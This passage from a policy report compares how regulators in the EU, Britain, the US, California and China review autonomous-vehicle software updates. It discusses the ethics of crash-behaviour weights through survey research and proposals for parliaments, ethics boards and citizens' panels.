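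Sidley reports that NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a January 2025 proposal for a federal programme on the safety, transparency and evaluation of automated vehicles. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes many pending bills in Congress that could create a federal framework and reform exemptions.

### California's permits

States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads, and California requires permits. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced revised rules on April 28, 2026, which also open the state to heavy driverless trucks. Since July 1, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic rule. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026),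 the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. The Department of Motor Vehicles can also send manufacturers formal information notices.

The notices could reveal part of what federal crash reports leave out. A car that swerves across a solid line may break a traffic rule without touching anyone, and the company would have to respond within three days, but only if a police officer saw the swerve. A legal swerve that frightens a cyclist will produce no notice.

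California can act faster than the federal government once it knows of a danger. NHTSA has to establish a defect before it can order a recall, whereas the state can suspend a company's permit, as it did with Cruise three weeks after the dragging. But a suspension stops the whole service, even if the only problem is one badly chosen weight.

### China's controls on over-the-air updates

China tightened its rules on updates in February 2025 through a joint notice from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which admits vehicle types to the market, and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees recalls. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission* explains that the notice covers the admission and recall of cars with driver assistance, as well as their over-the-air updates. Insurance Journal's *China's EV Automaker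 Xiaomi to Fix Assisted Driving Issue* (2025) reports that updates related to autonomous driving need regulatory approval. The rules are meant to stop manufacturers from using updates to hide defects or escape liability.

The robotaxi company would therefore need approval for the new weight even though it had found nothing wrong with the old one. Unlike the American system, this one does not separate repairs from improvements, so even an urgent fix has to pass through an official process. That process can still end in an update, as it did in September 2025, when Xiaomi sent one to 116,887 cars whose supervised motorway assistance might respond inadequately or warn drivers too late in extreme situations. The regulator announced the update as a recall.

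In China, 55 of the 190 vehicle recalls of all kinds in 2025 followed pressure from the market regulator (Internet Info Agency, 2026). Companies carried out 13 of the recalls over the air, covering 1.756 million vehicles, about a quarter of all vehicles recalled that year.

Draft rules from August 2025 would forbid companies from releasing over-the-air upgrades that they had not first filed with the authorities, according to Ge (2025) in *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*. *Smart Car OTA Industry Report, 2025-2026* gives January 1, 2026 as the start date for two national standards, a mandatory one for vehicle software updates and a recommended one for over-the-air recalls.

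China's most detailed requirements for automated driving take effect later. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China published a mandatory standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721:2026, on July 30, 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told the UN forum that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions. Until the standard applies, officials can require approval for an update but have no binding national standard for judging how well the revised car drives. The approval requirement lets the state reject an update, but it doesn't show how closely anyone examines the change.

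### What officials can see

The regulators differ as much in what reaches their desks as in what they can forbid. For the invented revision, the position in late 2026 is roughly this:

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| EU, including Germany | The company's assessment, approval documents and test results, if the change affects the approval | In-service reports and event logs |
| United Kingdom | Whatever the passenger permit requires | Whatever the passenger permit requires |
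| United States, federal | Usually nothing | Crash reports, then detailed records if NHTSA investigates |
| California | Permit documents | Alleged traffic violations and the company's answers |
| China | The company's application for approval | Information from defect investigations and recalls |

None of these regulators is publicly known to read the source code of every update. In this case, the code would show that 0.20 had become 0.18, but not how the change affected the car's behavior on the road. With a retrained network, officials would see millions of changed numbers and learn even less. It would be more useful to run the new software, or drive the car, through scenes the company did not choose. The EU regulation allows authorities to carry out their own tests, so they could put a dummy pedestrian ahead of the car and a dummy cyclist beside it, then move the pedestrian sideways until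 the car swerved.

NHTSA may get better information about one crash than a European authority has about an entire update, but only after someone has been hit. If a car swerved into a cyclist and NHTSA asked the developer the same questions it asked Waymo after the Santa Monica collision, NHTSA could learn that the old version would have braked and that a change to a single weight made the new version swerve.

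### Whether anyone reviews the ethics separately

No regulator in these systems is publicly known to examine an update's ethical effect separately from its safety. Some files are confidential, so an official may occasionally raise an ethical question in private. But none of the approval, reporting and recall procedures described above includes a separate ethical review.

The EU comes closest, because its safety approval contains ethical requirements. Like German law, they forbid weighting people by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. The system also may not prioritize the lives of the car's occupants over those of people outside it, and it should take the vulnerability of road users into account. As part of the technical approval, an authority could refuse a revision that broke these rules, but only if the revision was submitted to it.

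The new weight would probably pass all three requirements. The planner doesn't use anyone's age or gender, it doesn't favour the passengers, and its harm model treats both the pedestrian and the cyclist as vulnerable. The revision only moves some of the danger from one to the other, which the requirements don't cover.

The general safety standard would not stop it either. The EU regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an overall risk, for occupants and other road users together, that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. In the example, the overall risk falls. The definition also uses a human driver as the baseline, although the previous software version would be a better one for an update. An official could ask for injury estimates for each group under both versions to see how much worse off cyclists were, but the definition doesn't require that comparison.

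## Who should decide on changes to crash behaviour

In the invented example, the weight on worst harm is cut from 0.20 to 0.18. Someone has to make a value judgement about whether cyclists may bear more risk so that fewer people are injured overall. Someone also has to run technical checks that the new software shifts the risk as the company says and changes nothing else. If a car later swerves into a cyclist, someone has to investigate. One body could do all three tasks. In the United States, the company itself does nearly all the work on the value judgement and the checks.

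Choosing the values behind crash behaviour requires authority over the people who bear the risk, and engineering skill does not give anyone that authority. The engineers who check a change should have nothing to gain from its passing. Crash investigators should be independent of everyone else involved, because a crash may result from a bad target or a careless check rather than a fault in the code. The NTSB, for example, can recommend changes but cannot write vehicle rules, so it never has to investigate rules it wrote itself.

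Most revisions, such as repairing a detector that misses people lying on the road, only need checking. A revision also needs a decision about values when it moves risk from one group of people to another, which retraining can do unintentionally. A company could therefore estimate injuries to each group under the old and new versions, and refer the revision to whoever sets the values if any group's estimate rises by more than, say, 5%.

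### What manufacturers know and what they sell

Manufacturers know best what their sensors can detect and what else changing a weight will affect, but they also have to sell cars or rides. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) lists three aims that may conflict when someone programs crash behaviour: being consistent, not causing public outrage and not discouraging buyers.

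Mercedes-Benz faced this conflict in October 2016, when Christoph von Hugo, one of its safety managers, told *Car and Driver* that a self-driving car should save the people inside it because it can most reliably save them. *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (Sui, 2023) recounts critics' objection that this put passengers ahead of more vulnerable people, such as children. Daimler, then the parent company, said that the quotation misrepresented its position. It said that it had not decided to favour occupants, and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives.

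Von Hugo's argument is weak for collisions with pedestrians, which barely change the car's speed and so put its occupants in little danger. But Daimler did not say in its correction what the car would do instead. If every manoeuvre endangers someone, the software still has to pick one, even if it is programmed not to weigh lives.

### Approving of a car without wanting to buy it

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in 2015 and published the results in *Science* in 2016. In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one.

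Participants were much less keen to own such a car. In one survey, they imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each type of car, out of 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them. In another survey, they divided 100 points among several crash rules. They gave a car that killed its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car for themselves.

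Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want everyone else's car to minimise deaths but their own to protect them. Governments often solve such problems through regulation, but participants were reluctant to accept it here. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required the car to minimise deaths. This comparison does not isolate the effect of regulation, because the regulated car would sacrifice its passengers, while the question did not specify what the unregulated one would do. People may have disliked the sacrifice more than the regulation.

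The researchers' main worry is that a mandatory rule could lead to more deaths by delaying safer cars. If the drop in sales is real, a rough calculation supports them. If driverless cars prevented 80% of the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads, they would save 0.87 lives over that distance. If a rule cut sales by a third, the cars still sold would have to save about another 0.44 lives per 100 million miles to make up for the loss. Only 0.22 deaths would be left to prevent, so no crash rule could save enough lives.

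But what people say they would buy in ten years is weak evidence of such a drop, and even weaker for taxis, which passengers don't have to buy. People already ride in Waymo's cars, although the company has not published how the cars choose when every option is bad.

### Later surveys

Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan for *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*. They found a much smaller gap between the settings people thought all cars should have and those they would choose for their own. In Britain, 55.3% thought all cars should save the greater number, and 45.7% would choose that setting for their own car. In Japan, 54.6% wanted all cars to save pedestrians, and 56.9% would choose such a car themselves.

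The answers changed when participants thought about a young relative. If the relative was often a passenger, 57% in Britain and 40.2% in Japan chose a car that protected its occupants. If the relative was often a pedestrian, 50% in Britain and 74.3% in Japan chose one that protected pedestrians.

Other studies also suggest that people are less selfish than the American purchase figures imply. In an experiment by Frank and colleagues, reported in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, most participants favoured sacrificing the passenger even when judging from the passenger's point of view. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, found people surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves in experimental dilemmas, though participants in such experiments face no real danger.

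Sui asked 460 people in China whether they would design, and whether they would buy, a car that followed each of four rules:

| Rule | Would design it | Would buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger against pedestrians; between pedestrians, save the larger group | 83.9% | 77.4% |
| Keep the highest risk of death as low as possible | 58.3% | 55.7% |
| Save the larger group | 55.7% | 44.1% |
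| Protect the passenger | 39.1% | 41.5% |

In Sui's study, the most popular rule and the least popular one both sacrifice any number of pedestrians to save the passenger. The popular rule only adds what to do when no passenger is in danger, yet it had more than twice the support. This suggests that many participants responded to its more generous description or to the order of the questions (the popular rule always came last). The result therefore does not clearly support Sui's conclusion that people want a balance between self-sacrifice and reducing harm. The EU would not approve a car with either rule, because its regulation forbids giving priority to occupants.

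Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT’s moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self‑driving cars*, deny that moral cars and marketable cars differ. They argue that researchers showed people only cases that make saving the most lives look right. In one of their own cases, you can save five strangers from a trolley by diverting it onto your four children. Most people think you may choose not to divert it, so wanting to protect your family is not immoral.

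Furey and Hill's examples show that people don't always think it right to minimise deaths. But they offer no data on purchases, and what a parent may do in an emergency doesn't settle how a company should program its cars to treat other people's children. They also largely blame the Moral Machine for the conflict, yet the American surveys found that conflict in 2015, a year before the website opened.

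### Letting owners choose

If buyers disagree, a manufacturer could let each one decide. In 2017 Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob", a control that the car's user sets anywhere from altruist (others first) through impartial to egoist (passengers first). The manufacturer would only have to make sure the car followed the setting.

In a simplified version, the planner could minimise

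k × (risk to occupants) + (1 − k) × (risk to everyone else)

where k is 0 for a complete altruist, 0.5 for someone impartial and 1 for a complete egoist. In the brake-or-swerve example, braking gives the occupant a risk of 0.009 and other people a combined 0.180. Swerving raises the occupant's risk to 0.015 and lowers the others' to 0.145. The car swerves at any setting below about 0.85 and brakes above it. An egoist would therefore make the car hit the pedestrian instead of risking the cyclist, in order to lower his own risk by 0.006.

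The main objection to the knob is that neither the pedestrian nor the cyclist agreed to that setting. One reply is that drivers already impose risks on others without asking, for instance by buying a heavier car. But governments limit many of those risks, and tolerating some is not a reason to add another. The objection is much weaker against settings on the altruist side, where owners mostly put themselves at risk, though these settings can also endanger passengers who haven't agreed to them, such as a child in the back seat.

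Takaguchi and colleagues defend a "personal ethical setting" because, they argue, it would sell the most driverless cars and so save the most lives. They note that buyers might become morally or legally responsible for the results, and that insurers might charge more for some settings. Their evidence on sales is indirect, because they never asked how likely people were to buy a car that let them choose the setting. Instead, they compare participants' answers about each mandatory setting with their answers to a question asked before they learned what the settings were.

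Their data support the claim that choice increases sales. About 77% of British participants were likely to buy at least one of three cars, each with a different mandatory setting, but only 47% were likely to buy the one that saved its occupants. In Japan, 79% were likely to buy at least one of the cars, and 60% the one that saved pedestrians. But participants had to imagine that every car had the same setting, and some might feel differently about sharing the road with other people's cars that put their occupants first.

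The knob also makes little sense in a robotaxi. Either a passenger riding for ten minutes would have to choose how much danger to impose on strangers, or the company would choose and the decision would be back with the manufacturer.

### Rules precise enough for code

Regulators can take the choice away from companies only if their rules determine what the software does. SAFER's *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025) summarises a paper by Leon Sütfeld, Joshua Bronson and Lando Kirchmair, who analysed three traffic scenarios under German and EU law. They found the rules incomplete and exceptionally vague. Lawmakers wrote them for human readers and ignored that cars perceive their surroundings imprecisely and can only predict probabilities. If regulators don't turn the words into numbers, manufacturers must. Sütfeld and his co-authors argue that ethical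 decisions that affect public safety this much must not fall to private companies.

The phrase "at least as safe" in UN Regulation 157 is ambiguous. In the brake-or-swerve example, one company could read it as a limit on total risk and program its cars to swerve, another could read it as a limit on the risk to each person and program its cars to brake, and both could claim to follow the law.

Numbers fixed in law go out of date, however. Suppose the law said that a manoeuvre may not raise anyone's risk by more than 0.1. The swerve would be illegal because it raises the cyclist's risk by 0.125. If engineers refit the harm curve and her expected harm falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the calculated increase drops to 0.075 and the swerve becomes legal, although she is in as much danger as before. The limit would mean little unless the law also prescribed how to calculate risk, and that method would become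 outdated as researchers learned more about injuries. Regulation 157's model of a competent driver, with its fixed reaction times, already looks too lenient.

If the law is vague, each company chooses its own number, which goes out of date just as quickly as one set in law, and outsiders may never see it. Lawmakers could instead set a limit that expires, perhaps after four years, and let the regulator update the calculation method more often. Hölzer writes that Norbert Paulo and Kirchmair want a similar balance in their 2025 book, with requirements clear enough to restrain companies' self-interest but enough freedom for engineers to find good technical solutions. *Ethics of automated vehicles* goes further and argues against new traffic rules written only for automated cars. It proposes ethical goal functions, which build agreed aims into the software, though someone would still have to choose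 the numbers in them.

### A regulator that left ethics out

In 2018, Australia's National Transport Commission proposed eleven safety criteria for companies to use in certifying their own systems, and decided against a separate criterion for ethics. The commission reasoned that the safety criteria already covered most ethical questions and that another criterion might conflict with them. It also cited two Swedish researchers, Johansson and Nilsson, who argue that a car will rarely face a dilemma if it never attempts more than it can handle.

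Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues (2024), in *Government's Response to Ethical Dilemmas in Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, reply that no company can foresee every hazard. In their example, a child steps out from between parked cars in front of a self-driving car that has a motorcyclist close behind it. The car can either brake and kill the motorcyclist or drive on and kill the child. They add that a car that stops in every uncertain situation will confuse other road users and create new dangers.

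The commission was right that a cautious car will face fewer dilemmas. In this example, the car could slow down beside the parked cars or encourage the motorcyclist to drop back, as Rafiee and colleagues suggest for such cases. But the commission conceded that its criteria may not help a car make decisions involving human lives, and said that nobody could program such decisions anyway. The second claim is wrong, because any planner that brakes for the child has in effect put the motorcyclist at risk, whether or not its programmers thought about him.

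Rafiee and colleagues want ethics to be a mandatory criterion even without a consensus on what is right. Until there is an agreed definition of "unethical", a regulator could not fail a car on that ground, but it could require the company to state what its car does in a crash and then test whether the statement is true. This would fit their request for transparency about programmed priorities.

### Ethics boards and courts

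An independent ethics board could review the values behind a revision without waiting for new laws. Germany's commission shows that such a body can influence lawmakers. Its report helped pave the way for the 2021 act, according to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023). But the report left the central question of offsetting victims against one another unclear, and the commission stopped work long before any company had a specific revision for it to review. A permanent board would need access to test results and the power to delay a release. If the company appointed and paid the board's members, it could replace anyone who used that power.

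Courts decide after someone has been hurt. They can force a company to hand over internal records, which helps uncover failures, but a case may take years and may end in a private settlement. Each case also concerns one victim. A judge who hears from a cyclist hit by a swerving car doesn't hear from the pedestrians whom other swerves have saved. A company that fears lawsuits may also prefer the crash behaviour that is easiest to defend in court.

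Courts are better at striking down unacceptable rules than at choosing among acceptable ones. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court overturned a law that would have allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane, partly because the state may not sacrifice innocent passengers to save people on the ground. A court could also strike down a crash rule, but it could not easily decide whether a weight in that rule should be 0.18 or 0.20.

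### Combining public opinion with moral theory

Paulo and Kirchmair want the public's views to count without letting a survey settle moral questions by itself. They use a method called collective reflective equilibrium, which Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane developed from an idea of John Rawls. Researchers first collect people's preferences and remove those caused by bias or a badly designed question. They then compare the rest with moral theories that philosophers take seriously. The better a policy fits both the remaining preferences and the theories, the more support it has. If the result is unclear, Paulo and Kirchmair use human rights as a tie-breaker.

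For example, the surveys conflict on whether a car should spare the young, and so do moral theories. Kant's ethics forbids distinctions by personal features, while utilitarianism would favour younger people because they have more years to live. Human rights include a right not to suffer discrimination, which in most jurisdictions covers age, so the car should ignore age.

Hölzer welcomes the method but finds several gaps in it. Paulo and Kirchmair don't explain how much weight public opinion should have relative to theory. He argues that human rights may add no new moral reason, because Kant's ethics already forbids discrimination. They may also be compatible with several policies, and countries interpret them differently. He also wants researchers to discard preferences about features that cars cannot detect.

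Human rights can help as a tie-breaker because they have legal authority, so the objection that they add no new reason is not serious. A more important worry is that several policies may remain after the tie-breaker is applied. In the case of the pedestrian and the cyclist, no survey described here measured how people would trade one's risk against the other's. Utilitarians would accept more danger for cyclists if total injuries fell, but many of their critics would not. Both road users have the same right to life, so the tie-breaker doesn't help, and engineers still have no number for weighing one risk against the other.

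A citizens' panel could supply one. The organisers would choose perhaps a hundred residents at random, have experts brief them and let them discuss real trade-offs for several days. The organisers might ask whether the panel would accept five more injured cyclists a year to prevent 22 injuries to other people, and then change the numbers until most members changed their minds. Panel members could also reject the question. In Sui's survey, 11 people wrote that designers should avoid these dilemmas by making cars slower or less likely to fail, and a panel could explore that idea with an engineer.

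Whoever writes a panel's briefings can influence its answer, so cyclists, disabled people and manufacturers should all be able to challenge the briefings. A panel of a hundred people also has no right to bind everyone else, so its answer would take effect only if Parliament adopted it. If Parliament changed the answer, it could explain why in public.

### Whether values should differ by country

The British and Japanese surveys seem to support different settings for different countries, and people who live with a rule should have a say in it. A planner with written weights could load a different set for each country, but with a learned planner, engineers might have to train and test a separate version for each one. Each version would then be driven fewer miles, so dangerous faults would take longer to find. A car might also have to change its behaviour when it crossed a border.

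The surveys are a poor basis for national settings. Both samples were small groups of volunteers, and people disagreed almost as much within Japan as between the two countries. According to Takaguchi and colleagues, 149 of the 346 Japanese participants (43%) preferred saving the greater number to saving pedestrians, and a national setting would have gone against their preference.

It seems better for countries to share a minimum standard and differ only above it. No country should let a car choose victims by gender or social status, even if its citizens vote for it, because the people at risk include visitors and minorities. Local choice is better suited to deciding how much travel time to give up for safety near schools. Countries already set different speed limits, and a car can obey them without being given new values.

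### What should be public

People can't object to a value they don't know about. Rafiee and colleagues want public scrutiny of how cars make these decisions, but publishing everything would cause problems of its own. A company would lose trade secrets, attackers could look for ways to make its cars swerve, and competitors could tune their software to the hidden test scenes. A sensible arrangement might be:

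| Information | Who should see it |
|---|---|
| Ethical limits, weights and any stated priorities | Everyone |
| Estimated injuries to each group, for the old and new versions | Everyone |
| Results on known test scenes, including failures | Everyone |
| Hidden test scenes | The regulator, until it retires them |
| Source code, trained networks and training data | The regulator and crash investigators, on request |
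| Reconstructions of serious crashes | Everyone, without the victims' personal details |

The public would learn very little from weights alone, because few readers could work out what a weight of 0.18 means, and a learned planner may have no such number. A short description of what the car does in 20 standard scenes would be clearer and would let people compare companies whose software works in different ways. It also shouldn't help anyone exploit the cars much, since pedestrians can already see that self-driving cars stop for them.

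There is a good case for publishing formulas despite the trade-secret objection. A company may lose some competitive advantage, but outsiders might find a dangerous error before it causes a crash. Any reader could have found the error in the Munich planner's responsibility term.

### Two ways to divide the work

In a parliament-led system, a citizens' panel would advise and parliament would set a few limits, each with an expiry date. The vehicle regulator would use scenarios the company had not seen to test whether revisions stayed within those limits. A separate agency would investigate serious crashes and publish its findings.

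A board-led system would leave more to the industry. Each company would propose and publish its own values, within existing law. An independent ethics board, including representatives of pedestrians and cyclists, would approve or reject any revision that moved risk between groups. An accredited testing firm would check the software, and the government's crash investigators would examine failures.

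| | Parliament-led | Board-led |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | The regulator must hire engineers who understand modern planners | Strong, but the board relies on the company for much of its information |
| Independence | High, if the regulator runs its own tests | Depends on who appoints and pays the board and the testers |
| Speed | Years to set a limit, then weeks to check a revision | Weeks |
| Legitimacy | High, because voters can replace the people who set the limits | Lower, because nobody elected the board |

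Suppose the new weight reduces total injuries by 3% but raises cyclists' injuries by 8%. If parliament has capped the increase for any group at 5%, the regulator must reject the revision, and the company could then look for a version that swerves only when the next lane is clearly empty. A board with no fixed cap could weigh the 3% against the 8% and approve the revision. That decision might be the better one in this case, but cyclists would have no vote on it and couldn't predict the next one.

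The parliament-led system is therefore better for setting limits, and it is realistic in the EU, Britain and China, where officials already approve vehicles or updates. A board could still advise the regulator on cases that parliament had not foreseen. In the United States, companies could set up a board without waiting for Congress, but a company that refused to take part would not be reviewed unless a state required participation as a condition of its permit.

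Either system needs an exception for emergencies. A company that discovers its cars may drag someone under them should be able to stop the fleet immediately, without asking anybody. It should also be able to install a provisional repair, as long as it reports the change the same day and an outside body reviews it within, say, 30 days. Without that deadline, companies would have a reason to call every revision an emergency.
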